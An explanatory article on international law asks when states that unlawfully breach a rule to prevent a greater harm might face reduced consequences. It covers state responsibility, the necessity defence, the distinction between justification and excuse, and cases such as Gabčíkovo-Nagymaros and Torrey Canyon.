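# Reduced legal consequences for unlawful unilateral acts that prevent a greater harm in international law

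## How international law treats a breach and where leniency can enter

International law is the set of rules that states accept as binding between themselves, mainly through treaties and custom, which is general practice that states follow because they regard it as law. A state that breaks one of these rules is responsible for the breach and must stop it and repair the injury. States sometimes break a rule deliberately to prevent something worse. Belgium invoked necessity when it sent troops into the Congo in 1960. Hungary abandoned its part of a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia, arguing that finishing it would have been an ecological disaster.

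A legal system can declare such an act lawful, treat it like any other breach, or hold it unlawful but reduce the legal consequences. The last response is *mitigation*. The *acting state* is the state that commits the unlawful act to prevent a greater harm. The *target state* is the state whose rights the act infringes, whether or not that state caused the danger.

Most of the general law on breach is in one text, the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which lawyers usually call the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law. The UN General Assembly "took note" of the Articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments, but it has left open whether to turn them into a convention. Although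 the Articles are not a treaty, courts use them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) lists 154 instances, from 1973 to January 2010, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles or their earlier drafts. Most lawyers now treat the bulk of the text as customary international law. Some of it went further than existing law when the Commission wrote it, as the Commission acknowledges in places in the commentary.

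### Rules of conduct and rules of consequence

The Articles rest on a distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must or must not do, such as staying out of a neighbour's territory, performing a treaty or protecting foreign embassies. Secondary rules determine what happens once a state has broken a primary rule. Roberto Ago, who gave the project its basic structure, insisted on keeping the two separate, and the Articles cover only secondary rules.

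Leniency can enter through the primary rules, by changing what states may do, or through the secondary rules, by keeping the prohibition and changing only the consequences of breaking it. The secondary rules are mostly defaults. Under Article 55, states that agree on an obligation may also agree that its breach will carry only particular consequences. The members of the World Trade Organization have done roughly this, with a dispute system that aims at the withdrawal of the offending measure and treats compensation only as a stopgap. States could likewise write reduced consequences for harm-preventing breaches into a treaty without changing the general law.

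An invented case helps show how the rules fit together. A tank at a privately owned chemical plant starts leaking into a river just upstream of an international border. A city downstream of the border gets its drinking water from the river. The downstream state's government phones the upstream government all night and gets no answer, so before dawn it sends a team of unarmed engineers across the border without permission. They close the valve, but to reach it they demolish a pumping station worth 2 million euros, which also belongs to the plant's owner.

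### From an act to a wrongful act

Article 2 sets two conditions for an internationally wrongful act. The conduct, whether an action or an omission, must be attributable to a state, and it must breach an obligation that binds that state at the time.

A state can act only through people, and the rules of *attribution* determine whose conduct counts as its own. Anything a government organ does in that capacity counts, from the head of state down to a local council, even if the official exceeds his instructions. So does the conduct of people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The conduct of private persons and companies does not count merely because they are the state's nationals or have their registered office there. In the example, the engineers' entry is an act of the downstream state, which sent them, but the leak is not an act of the upstream state.

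The upstream government may still have broken the law, because it owes *due diligence*, the duty of a state to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm the rights of other states. The standard example is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, decided by the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, and the Court held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that the mines were there and warned nobody. Britain did not have to show that Albania had laid them, and it recovered the full amount of its claim. An upstream government that knew its chemical works was leaking and did nothing would be in a similar position. Its breach might then entitle the downstream state to take *countermeasures*, which are non-forcible steps that would otherwise be unlawful, taken to make a lawbreaking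 state comply.

The engineers infringed the target state's sovereignty when they crossed into its territory, even though their intentions were good. The International Law Commission explains that, unless the primary rule requires a particular state of mind, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". There is also no general requirement that the act cause damage. Even if a domestic emergency statute had ordered the mission, the crossing would still be a breach, because a state cannot use its own law to escape an international obligation.

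At this stage the acting state can raise a defence. Articles 20 to 25 contain six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness":

- consent by the target state
- self-defence
- countermeasures
- force majeure, an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes performance materially impossible
- distress, where an official has no other reasonable way to save his own life or the lives of people in his care
- *necessity*, where breaking the obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril

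The state that pleads the defence must prove it. A successful defence only suspends the obligation, which applies again as soon as the circumstance ends. Article 27 also leaves open whether the acting state must pay for the material loss it caused, because the Commission reasoned that a state could otherwise shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent one. In the dam case, Hungary accepted that necessity, even if the Court upheld it, would not release it from compensating its partner.

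### What a responsible state owes, and to whom

If no defence applies, the responsible state immediately has two duties, whether or not anyone demands performance. It must stop the act if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, give assurances that the act will not be repeated. It must also make full *reparation*. In the Factory at Chorzów case in 1928, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act".

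Reparation takes three forms, alone or together. *Restitution* restores the situation that existed before the breach, for example by returning a seized ship. A state need not provide it where that is materially impossible, or where the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit the injured state would get from restitution instead of money. *Compensation* is payment for damage that money can measure. *Satisfaction* addresses injury that money can't measure, chiefly the affront of the breach itself. It may consist of an acknowledgement, an expression of regret, an apology or a court's declaration that the act was unlawful, but it must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliate the state that gives it. These remedies are not punishment, and international law has no punitive damages between states even for the gravest breaches. In the leak case, the breach ended when the engineers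 went home, but the acting state would still owe the price of the pumping station and probably an apology for the crossing.

These rules limit what a state must pay in some cases. Compensation excludes damage that is too remote from the breach, and under Article 39 a tribunal must take account of the injured side's wilful or negligent contribution to the injury. But the Articles have no general rule reducing reparation because the breach prevented a greater harm. A reduction on that ground would have to come through the existing limits or a new rule.

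The injured state has the primary right to demand all this. States owe some obligations to the international community as a whole, and when one of these is breached, every other state may invoke responsibility too. These obligations overlap heavily with *peremptory norms*, rules from which the community of states allows no departure, even by treaty. The International Law Commission counts among them the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, and the right of peoples to self-determination. These norms leave much less room for leniency. None of the six defences can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. If the breach is gross or systematic, other states must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it, and forgiveness by the victim does not end the interest that all other states have in the matter.

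### The ban on force

The most important primary rule for harm-preventing action abroad is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. It prohibits member states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. The ban does not apply to an operation if the territorial government consents to it. Without consent, the Charter has two exceptions to the ban.

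One exception to the ban on force is authorisation by the Security Council, the fifteen-member body that can order or permit measures against a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The UN's founders expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever did. Since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council has instead authorised willing states to use force themselves. It later did so also to protect civilians from atrocities inside a single country. Any of the five permanent members can veto an authorisation. The other exception is self-defence under Article 51, which requires an armed attack and so does not cover a leaking tank, however many people it poisons.

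Article 2(4) prohibits force whatever its objective, according to Claus Kress's *On the Principle of Non-Use of Force in Current International Law* (2019). States and scholars used to argue that the ban did not cover force for a benign purpose, such as rescuing nationals or ending atrocities, but Kress judged that nobody seriously maintains this any longer. It is less settled whether very small intrusions count as uses of force, because states do not consistently condemn them as such. The classification matters because necessity is available as a defence for lesser violations of territory but not for forcible measures.

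Kress's example is the German evacuation of citizens from Libya in 2011. An air force jet flew in without express permission, and Germany claimed that Libya had tacitly consented by not answering its request. Kress considers this claim weak. The International Law Commission's commentary supports him, since it says that a state must actually express its consent and that others may not presume it because the state would have agreed if asked. He thinks necessity would have been a plausible plea if the flight stayed below the threshold of force. Germany did not make that plea, perhaps because it did not want to assert that such a threshold exists. Necessity would be similarly plausible for the engineers in the leak case, because unarmed people with tools are hard to describe as a use of force. It would not be available for a company of soldiers who took the works at gunpoint, which would clearly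 be a use of force.

### Why so few of these questions reach a judge

Usually no judge works through these steps, because an international court can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. They can consent for the particular case or in advance, for instance by a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice. After an Israeli airliner was destroyed over Bulgaria in July 1955, Israel, the United States and the United Kingdom all began proceedings against Bulgaria at the Court. It held that it had no jurisdiction over Israel's claim, and the other two governments withdrew theirs, so the Court never ruled on whether Bulgaria had acted lawfully.

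Responsibility arises with the breach, whether or not a court rules on it. But without a court, the parties have to negotiate the consequences or leave them unsettled, and the attitude of other governments then matters a great deal.

### Four points at which leniency can enter

Leniency can enter this sequence at four points: the rule is interpreted so that there is no breach, a defence succeeds, the breach stands but the remedy is reduced, or other states and UN bodies choose not to pursue the breach. The leak case has a different outcome at each point.

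Suppose first that the two states have a river treaty with a clause on emergency access, and a tribunal reads it to cover the engineers. The acting state has then done nothing unlawful and owes no reparation, though the treaty may separately require it to pay for what it broke. The target state would itself break the law if it seized a vessel in retaliation. Every other party to a treaty with the same clause can now rely on the same reading. A narrow reading of one rule doesn't excuse a breach of another. If the tribunal finds that the crossing was too slight to be "force", the acting state has not breached Article 2(4), but it has still violated the target state's territorial sovereignty.

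Without such a treaty, the acting state might plead necessity. If the plea succeeds, the crossing is not wrongful while the peril lasts, and the target state again has no right to take countermeasures. Once the valve is shut, the engineers must leave. Article 27 leaves open who pays for the pumping station, so the acting state may owe 2 million euros even if its plea succeeds.

If the plea fails, perhaps because the engineers could have shut a water intake on their own side of the border, a tribunal would declare the entry unlawful but might order little more. It could treat that declaration as sufficient satisfaction for the crossing, and under Article 39 it could reduce the compensation if the works' owner negligently contributed to the loss of the station. In the Corfu Channel case, for example, the British Navy swept the channel for mines after the explosions without Albania's permission.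 The Court declared that this violated Albanian sovereignty and that the declaration was in itself appropriate satisfaction. Albania had asked for nothing more, however, so the case does not show that the Court would have refused a larger remedy.

The last possibility is that no one brings the breach before a tribunal. The upstream government, embarrassed about the leak, protests briefly or not at all, and neighbouring states and the Security Council stay silent. The entry is still a breach, but no one seeks compensation for it. The target state loses its claim only if it waives it or, by its conduct, acquiesces in its lapse. A waiver must be unequivocal, and delay alone does not end a claim. In the Tagliaferro case of 1903, an umpire admitted a claim 31 years after the injury because the claimant government had given notice of it immediately. Third states cannot extinguish the claim by staying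 silent, because the right to compensation belongs to the target state.

A reduced remedy and a decision not to press the matter both leave the act unlawful, so both are mitigation in the sense used here. Reading the rule to permit the act is not mitigation, because it narrows the prohibition itself. Defences are harder to classify. A justified act is lawful and an excused one is still a wrong, but the International Law Commission writes of circumstances that "justify or excuse" a state's conduct without distinguishing between the two.

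## The argument for keeping the ban and softening the consequence

Philosophers have long separated two kinds of defence that the International Law Commission did not distinguish. In 1956 the philosopher J. L. Austin described them as two ways of answering an accusation. We can offer a *justification*, accepting responsibility for the act but denying that it was bad, or an *excuse*, in which we "admit that it was bad but don't accept full, or even any, responsibility". Jure Vidmar (2015) argues in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility* that international law should adopt Austin's distinction.

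Whether an act is justified or only excused also affects people other than the accused. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* gives the example of prisoners who break out of jail. The guards have no right to use force to stop a justified escape, because it is lawful. They may resist an escape that is only excused, because it is still unlawful, even though a court would not hold the prisoners accountable afterwards. The same applies to the engineers who crossed the border to close the leaking valve. The upstream state's border guards could properly turn them back if the engineers had only an excuse, but not if they had a justification.

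Austin's words "full, or even any" cover both complete excuses, which remove responsibility, and partial ones, which only reduce it. Writers on international law tend not to distinguish them consistently. Vidmar wrote in 2015 that excuses "mitigate against responsibility", but in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity* (2017) he wrote that the wrongdoer may be released from it. In the leak case, the difference could decide whether the acting state pays something for the pumping station or nothing.

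Older texts on state responsibility used the language of excuse quite freely. According to the International Law Commission, a 1930 conference at The Hague worked from a list of circumstances in which states could "decline their responsibility", and considered that provocation by the injured person could affect the extent of their responsibility. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice later listed "excuses" in his work on treaties, according to a United Nations record of the Commission's debates. The 2001 Articles instead speak of "precluding wrongfulness", which Opinio Juris' *Emerging Voices* (2015) interprets as the language of justification. A regime of excused but wrongful acts is therefore a scholarly proposal with only patchy support in the text of the Articles.

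### Speeding to hospital

Vaughan Lowe made the best-known version of the proposal in a 1999 article subtitled "A Plea for Excuses". As Vidmar retells it, Lowe gives the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit on an emergency run to hospital. A legislature that wants to spare this driver can write an exception into the traffic code, or it can leave the code alone and make sure nobody prosecutes him.

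Lowe expected an exception to lead more people to speed because it relaxes the limit itself. Someone has to word the exception in advance, and drivers then interpret it generously in their own favour. If the limit has no exception, every driver who exceeds it breaks the law, and an official considers each explanation individually. This is a conjecture about how people behave, and drivers might learn about a steady habit of not prosecuting as quickly as they would learn about a written exception. The two methods would then have much the same effect on incentives.

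According to the summary in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Key debates*, Lowe also distinguished an injured state's right to waive reparation from a right to release other states from their duty to obey the law. He argued that violating an obligation concerns the wider community even when two states created it purely between themselves. Vidmar goes further, arguing that the injured state can release the wrongdoer from the consequences but has no power to declare afterwards that no wrong took place. Both arguments concern breaches that have already happened. If the upstream government had answered the phone and agreed to let the engineers in, there would have been no breach, but if it says the next morning that it doesn't mind, it only gives up its claim.

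The same preference for a strict ban with lenient consequences appeared much earlier in the debate about armed intervention. India invaded East Pakistan in 1971, during a campaign of mass killing there, and the territory became Bangladesh. In 1973, Thomas Franck and Nigel Rodley wrote that a large power might, in rare cases, intervene selflessly to rescue an oppressed people. They saw no need for a general law to cover such cases, because "all legal systems provide for mitigating circumstances". They thought it wiser to outlaw absolutely conduct that is almost always harmful than to draft exceptions for rare cases.

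This argument depends heavily on the words "almost always". If most interventions are pretexts, an exception will mainly serve people who abuse it, and a flat ban with occasional leniency seems better. The case for a ban is much weaker for a kind of act that usually does good, because most of the people it labels as wrongdoers would deserve approval.

### The cabin boy

Franck later found his model in an English criminal case, R v Dudley and Stephens (1884). The yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic and left four men in an open boat with almost no food. After nearly three weeks Tom Dudley, the captain, with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was seventeen and already ill. The survivors ate the body, and a passing ship picked them up a few days later. The court held that necessity was no defence to murder and sentenced Dudley and Stephens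 to death. The Crown commuted the sentence, and they served six months.

The conviction left the law of murder unchanged, so the next starving crew could claim no right to kill anyone. The sentence was short in recognition of what the men had been through. Franck (2002) applied the same approach to armed force in *What, eat the cabin boy?*, subtitled "Uses of force that are illegal but justifiable". The word "justifiable" can mislead, because the sailors, who were convicted of murder and given a light sentence, had no justification in Austin's terms.

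In 1999 Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, asked what a group of states should have done if they had been ready to stop the genocide in Rwanda and a permanent member of the Security Council had blocked them. They could have obeyed the UN Charter and let the victims die, or broken it to save them. Franck (2003) was worried by this case in *The Use of Force in International Law*, but thought the choice too stark. He read the record of the UN's main bodies as showing that they sometimes waive the prohibition on force in extreme cases. The state that used force has to show credible evidence of the emergency, good faith, proportionate means and reasonable aims. He described the result as "less a new rule than the flexible application of existing rules".

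Franck's account does not quite match the English case. The Crown commuted the sentence without reinterpreting the crime of murder, but in Franck's account the UN bodies that show leniency also interpret the Charter, and their practice shapes what its text means. He conceded that non-lawyers might see little difference between interpreting a treaty in this way and changing it. His theory therefore combines mitigation, in which the act stays illegal but its consequences are reduced, with the separate idea that the rule itself gradually changes.

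In the English case, a court could also compel the sailors to appear, and the government had an acknowledged power of mercy. International law has no reliable equivalent of either, and Robert Sloane (2012) makes this a central objection in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity in the Law of State Responsibility*. He notes that in national law, a person who pleads that he chose the lesser evil acts at his own risk. He may be wrong about the facts, but his own opinion about which evil was worse counts for nothing, because the community's ranking decides. A legislature sets that ranking, at least roughly. Almost every national system, for instance, places life above property. Courts settle the hard cases, and the police enforce the result. Sloane doubts that general international law contains a ranking nearly complete enough. No legislature has told the downstream government how to weigh a city's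 drinking water against territorial sovereignty, and probably no court will.

Franck answered that the "jurying" takes place in four other forums: the International Court of Justice, the political bodies of the UN, regional organisations, and public opinion. He thought the main responsibility falls on the diplomats who sit in the international and regional bodies. Vidmar admits that the lack of a court with compulsory jurisdiction is "a potent problem" and looks for a partial substitute in UN votes and in decisions to recognise new states.

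These answers succeed only in part. A vote can show whether other governments will tolerate an act, but they can vote without hearing evidence, giving reasons or treating similar cases alike. Franck himself wrote that member states' self-interest drives much of what the UN's political bodies do. The target state can therefore rely on a vote much less than on a trial.

Still, the objection is weaker against some forms of leniency than others. Sloane accepts that necessity can be valuable, even indispensable, within a particular regime that defines it clearly and has effective institutions to police it, and he gives international trade law as a strong example. States that wanted mitigation could therefore meet much of his objection by writing it into a treaty with its own tribunal. He would also keep contextual judgment in the general law, and ends by asking for a more open appraisal of the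 interests in conflict. A tribunal also does less harm by wrongly reducing a remedy than by wrongly accepting a full justification, which would declare an unlawful act lawful.

### Blum's case for a real defence

Some people who share Franck's moral intuition want the law to go further than mercy. In *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"*, Gabriella Blum (2010) asks why a soldier who breaks the laws of war to save lives should be a criminal at all. These laws limit how armed forces may fight, whoever started the war. They don't permit a commander to break a rule because doing so would help him win, since the drafters had already allowed for military necessity. Blum accepts that, but she is puzzled that the laws also exclude *humanitarian necessity*, the plea that breaking the rule caused less suffering than obeying it would have.

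She tests the idea on three cases. The Israeli army used local residents to help arrest suspected militants in the West Bank, and claimed this reduced the danger to neighbours if an arrest turned violent. An interrogator tortures a prisoner to learn about an imminent attack. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and defenders of the bombings say they ended a war that would have killed more people. Existing law treats all three as violations, even if they prevented greater harm.

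Blum considers several defences of this absolutism. One is that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. Another is that exceptions do more harm than good in the long run, because of uncertainty, slippery slopes and the spread of bad practices. Others rest on how states make and enforce the laws of war. She concludes that none convincingly explains a blanket exclusion.

Her proposed defence would exempt a person from criminal liability on three conditions:

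- he designed the act to minimise harm to people other than his own compatriots
- he could reasonably expect the act to be the direct cause of that reduction in harm
- no less harmful course would have produced a similar humanitarian result

The condition about compatriots is so strict that a general could not defend bombing an enemy city by counting the lives it saved among his own soldiers.

Blum and Franck therefore disagree about the verdict. Blum notes that Franck saw no need to change the law formally and preferred to accommodate humanitarian intervention through "mitigation" by interpretation. Under her proposal, a court would acquit a soldier who meets the test, whereas under the approach taken to Dudley and Stephens it would convict him and give him a short sentence. Blum has good reason to care about the verdict, because she is writing about individuals who face prison and disgrace.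 Under her defence, the soldier would also know beforehand what he may do, whereas under mitigation he would have to act without knowing whether the court will be lenient.

Blum keeps the underlying rules as they are and adds only a justification for breaking them. By Lowe's reasoning, even that would weaken the prohibition, since armies would plan around the new defence. Blum acknowledges the danger, writing that the whole project of the laws of war would collapse if a state could flatten an enemy capital and say that it had shortened the war. She would therefore draft the conditions tightly. The choice between her approach and Lowe's depends on whether one trusts people more to word an exception in advance or to judge hard cases afterwards, though neither is easy to trust in an international system with few judges.

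### Dividing the defences

Vidmar proposes dividing the Articles' defences by the kind of rule they belong to, to give leniency after the event a proper place in the law of state responsibility.

Vidmar treats justifications as part of the primary rules. A state that fights in self-defence, with Security Council authorisation or at the territorial government's invitation has not breached the ban on force, so the secondary rules do not apply. Excuses belong to the secondary rules. An excused act is still clearly a breach, and the only issue is how much responsibility follows. His main examples of excuses are necessity and distress. No general rule allows a military aircraft to enter foreign airspace without consent because of a storm, but the governments affected have generally accepted that explanation. He accepts that distress can be either a justification or an excuse, depending on the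 circumstances.

He then adds two controversial items to the possible excuses: humanitarian intervention without Security Council authorisation and anticipatory self-defence (force against an attack that has not yet begun). Both would remain unlawful, but the state that used force might hope for softer consequences.

Sloane agrees that the Articles mix the two kinds of defence. He classes consent and self-defence as justifications, and distress and force majeure as excuses. His history of necessity also partly supports Vidmar. He argues that in classical law, necessity excused a state whose existence was in danger, and the state generally had to pay reparations once the danger passed. Article 25 turned this excuse into a justification and extended it from survival to any "essential interest".

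But Sloane denies that the theory behind excuses makes sense for states. National criminal law, he explains, contains two ideas of necessity. Under the choice-of-evils idea, an act is justified because the actor did the right thing by preventing the greater harm. Duress of circumstances instead excuses the actor because fear or pressure overwhelmed a normal human being. Sloane quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes: "Detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife." This reasoning doesn't apply to states, which don't have human emotions. Governments also put pressure on one another constantly, so a general excuse for states under severe diplomatic or economic pressure would destabilise the international system.

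Vidmar replies that states act only through people, some of whom really are frightened. A pilot who crosses a border to save his life commits a breach that the law attributes to his state. Vidmar also points out that defences exist in tort law as well as criminal law. Tort law deals with civil wrongs such as negligence, and the law of state responsibility borrows heavily from it.

The example of the pilot works well for distress, but it gives little reason to excuse a cabinet that meets for a week, takes legal advice and then sends a mission across a border. The point about torts shows that states can have excuses even though they are not criminals, but it doesn't identify what, other than human weakness, would excuse them.

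One of Sloane's own asides suggests a better reply. He notes that a lawmaker concerned with deterrence might abolish the excuse of duress and allow only mitigation, which a decision maker would grant afterwards. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen reasoned similarly, writing that at the moment of greatest temptation "the law should speak most clearly and emphatically to the contrary". A tribunal could reduce the consequences because of the harm that the act prevented, without needing a theory about the feelings of states or asking whether anyone in the government was afraid.

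However, that reply makes leniency depend on the harm prevented, so someone has to weigh that harm against the harm done, and Sloane's complaint about missing institutions applies again. The reply also makes Vidmar's label for an unauthorised rescue, an excused lesser evil, slightly odd. In national law, choosing the lesser evil usually justifies an act, though Vidmar recognises that the same reasoning can support either a justification or an excuse. He means roughly that there is a moral case for a justification but no legal rule has granted one. "Mitigation" is probably a less confusing word for that.

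Criminal law theorists also disagree about whether justification and excuse are cleanly separate. In *Justification as Excuse Plus*, James Edwards (2025) sets out an account in which a justification contains the conditions of an excuse. A person is justified only if he has an undefeated reason to act and would still have had an excuse without that reason. Suppose that the downstream state had sent its engineers on a wild rumour, and they found by luck that the tank was leaking. There was a good reason to close the valve. But if the tank had been sound, nothing would have excused the intrusion, so on this account the mission was not justified. An international tribunal that used the account would have to examine what the acting state knew beforehand as well as what it achieved.

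Armed force raises a harder problem for Vidmar. *The Limited Necessity of Resort to Force* rejects necessity as a defence to unlawful force, arguing that in this part of the law necessity only restricts force that has some other legal basis. Article 26 is another obstacle. It bars defences for breaches of peremptory norms, and Vidmar assumes that the ban on unlawful force is such a norm. He points out that Article 26 covers wrongfulness and does not mention responsibility, but he accepts that neither the injured state nor the international community can release a state from responsibility for unlawful force. He even considers it too far-fetched to say that the NATO members were released from responsibility for bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999.

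He thinks other states may relax their own duty not to recognise the situation that the force created. That does soften the consequence, but the acting state still bears responsibility for the breach. His scheme offers more to a state whose breach falls short of force, such as an unarmed border crossing to close a valve, because no peremptory norm applies.

### When a tolerated breach becomes a precedent

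States help make international law through what they do, whereas a prosecutor who lets a speeding driver go does not change the traffic code. If one state breaks a rule and the others go along with it, their conduct may count as practice that helps form a new custom, or as evidence of how to read a treaty.

According to Vidmar, Anthea Roberts (2008) argues in *Legality vs. Legitimacy* that illegal uses of force cannot be justified. States already interpret the rules on force inventively, and an accepted category of forgivable violations would give them one more argument. Tolerated violations could also alter the prohibition itself. Supporters of the Kosovo intervention said it was unique and set no precedent, but people who wanted looser rules have cited it as a precedent ever since.

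Vidmar replies that this happens because lawyers mix up justifications and excuses. If they kept the two apart, an excused breach could not count as practice in favour of a new permission, because everyone would have accepted that it was a breach. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, which Franck quotes, helps Vidmar's argument. The Court held that the significance of conduct contrary to a rule depends on the ground the state offers for it. If a state relies on a new right or an unprecedented exception, and other states share that view in principle, this may tend to change custom. A state that admits the breach and asks for leniency claims no new right, and governments that agree to be lenient do not endorse one.

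So Vidmar's reply works logically, but in practice it requires governments to say which kind of defence they are making, and they rarely want to admit a breach. Germany avoided admitting one by claiming tacit consent for its flight into Libya. Silence from other states is just as hard to classify. A government that doesn't protest may think the act was lawful, or that it was unlawful but forgivable, or it may simply want to avoid a quarrel. UN diplomats know, as Franck observed, that every action they take or fail to take will become a precedent, but they cannot control how later governments describe it.

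Roberts's objection therefore holds where the acting state claims to have done nothing wrong and other states stay silent. It is much weaker where the acting state acknowledges the breach at the time and other states say openly that they are reducing the consequences without changing the rule. If repeated often enough, such statements could become state practice, but the resulting custom would concern how to treat a breach, and the original act would still be prohibited.

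## Necessity: breaking an obligation to avert a grave and imminent peril

Necessity fits the case of a state that breaks a rule to prevent something worse more closely than the other five defences in the Articles on State Responsibility. A state can plead it against another state that has done nothing wrong, whereas consent, self-defence and countermeasures all depend on something the target state has done. Unlike force majeure, necessity covers deliberate choices, and it covers a wider range of dangers than distress does.

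A defence this broad is easy to abuse. The International Law Commission gives as perhaps the classic abuse the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, when the German Chancellor told the Reichstag that "necessity knows no law". The Commission therefore worded Article 25 negatively, so that a state may not invoke necessity unless its case meets every one of these conditions:

- the act protects an essential interest
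- a grave and imminent peril threatens that interest
- the act is the only way to protect it
- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states whose rights it infringes, or of the international community as a whole
- the obligation does not itself rule out the plea
- the acting state did not contribute to the situation

### A bombed tanker and a disputed custom

In March 1967 the Liberian oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto submerged rocks off the coast of Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began spilling oil towards the English coast. A ship there is ordinarily subject only to the authority of the state whose flag it flies, so Britain had no obvious right to destroy it. After several other attempts to deal with the oil had failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn what was left, and no state protested. According to the International Law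 Commission, Britain offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger and said that it had decided to bomb only when all other means had failed.

The facts fit Article 25 very well. The oil was already in the water, Britain had tried less drastic methods first, and Liberia's interest was in a ship that had run aground. The Commission cites the incident as evidence that necessity is part of customary law.

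Sloane thinks the incident is weak evidence because Britain claimed no legal entitlement. Other governments' silence is hard to read as acceptance of a plea of necessity that Britain never made. Soon afterwards, states concluded a treaty on intervention against oil spills at sea. Sloane argues that one can equally infer from this that they did not want to leave such cases to the affected state's judgement.

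Sloane finds the same problem in the other environmental precedents. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas because it feared that hunters would exterminate the herd, and its foreign minister wrote of the "absolute necessity" of immediate measures. Sloane replies that the minister was using the word in its ordinary sense, not making a legal plea. When the minister defended Russia's seizure of British sealing ships, he suggested force majeure and an analogy with self-defence. A century later Canada seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, on the high seas and called the arrest necessary to stop overfishing. But Canada did not believe it had broken the law, so it saw nothing to excuse. The International Court of Justice had no jurisdiction and never ruled on the seizure.

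Sloane's most serious criticism is that the Court and the Commission relied on each other to establish the rule's authority. In 1997 the Court declared necessity part of customary law and cited only the Commission's draft. In 2001 the Commission cited that statement in support of Article 25, and in 2004 the Court again treated the article as custom without analysing state practice. An arbitral tribunal had called the Commission's proposal "controversial" as late as 1990. Sloane found no international tribunal that had upheld a plea of necessity on the merits before the twenty-first century.

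This is a good argument about how Article 25 became law, but it probably comes too late to change the article's status, because courts and tribunals now apply it routinely and states that plead necessity argue within its terms. Few pleas have succeeded, however, so lawyers know much more about what fails the article's conditions than about what satisfies them.

### The conditions, tested on Hungary's dams

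The leading case on the conditions is the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube for electricity, flood control and navigation. Hungary suspended and then abandoned its share of the work in 1989, and later told the Court that a "state of ecological necessity" had existed. Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place, denied this. Both sides accepted the Commission's 1980 draft, nearly identical to Article 25, as the test.

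The International Court of Justice had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concern for the region's natural environment met the condition of an *essential interest*. It relied on the Commission's view that essential interests go beyond a state's existence and that what counts as one depends on the particular case.

The older law protected only a state's survival. In the Russian Indemnity case of 1912, the Ottoman Empire had paid a war debt to Russia late and argued that insurrections and wars had ruined its finances. The tribunal accepted that these difficulties were extremely serious but rejected the defence, because paying about six million francs would not have endangered the empire's existence. Sloane believes Article 25 would probably have given the Ottomans a sound defence. That seems doubtful, since the tribunal also found that they could have borrowed the money, and Article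 25 excludes the defence when a state has a lawful alternative.

The 2001 text also covers more interests than the 1980 draft, which was limited to an essential interest "of the State" that acted. Article 25 drops those words, and the International Law Commission explains that the interest may belong to the international community as a whole. A state can therefore plead necessity for an act that mainly protects other countries.

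Hungary's plea failed mainly on the second condition, a *grave and imminent peril*. The International Court of Justice agreed that a peril is a kind of risk rather than damage that has already happened. But the acting state has to establish that the peril exists when it acts, and fear of a possible peril is not enough. "Imminent" means close at hand, though a distant peril can still qualify if it is already clearly "certain and inevitable".

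The Court applied this test separately to the two parts of the project:

- At Nagymaros, the dangers from the upstream reservoir were mostly long-term and depended on how intensively the operators ran the power plant at peak hours, and nobody had yet settled the operating rules. Downstream, erosion of the riverbed might have affected Budapest's drinking water. The Court took this more seriously, but dredging for building materials had already deepened the river there before 1980, so the danger did not come entirely from the dams.
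- In the Gabčíkovo sector, Hungary feared for groundwater, plants and animals. The harm would have come from slow natural processes with effects that were hard to predict. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had itself reported that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction.

Both sides had filed large amounts of scientific evidence, but the Court declined to decide which side's science was better. Hungary had repeatedly described the ecological effects as uncertain and asked for more studies, and that uncertainty, however serious, could not by itself establish a peril.

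The International Law Commission applies a slightly less strict test. It recognises that informed experts will often disagree about environmental dangers or the safety of large structures. Some uncertainty does not necessarily defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. One way to reconcile this with the Court's judgment is to require strong proof of the danger itself but allow uncertainty about its timing and extent.

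Neither formula deals well with a danger that is unlikely but enormous. Suppose engineers show convincingly that a cracked dam has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing this month and drowning a city across the border. The collapse is not certain or inevitable, but a tribunal could still call a well-proven one-in-ten chance an established peril, because the Court treated peril as a form of risk. The Hungarian case did not require the Court to decide this. The condition may also make a cautious state wait for firm evidence, and by then the remaining options may be fewer and more violent.

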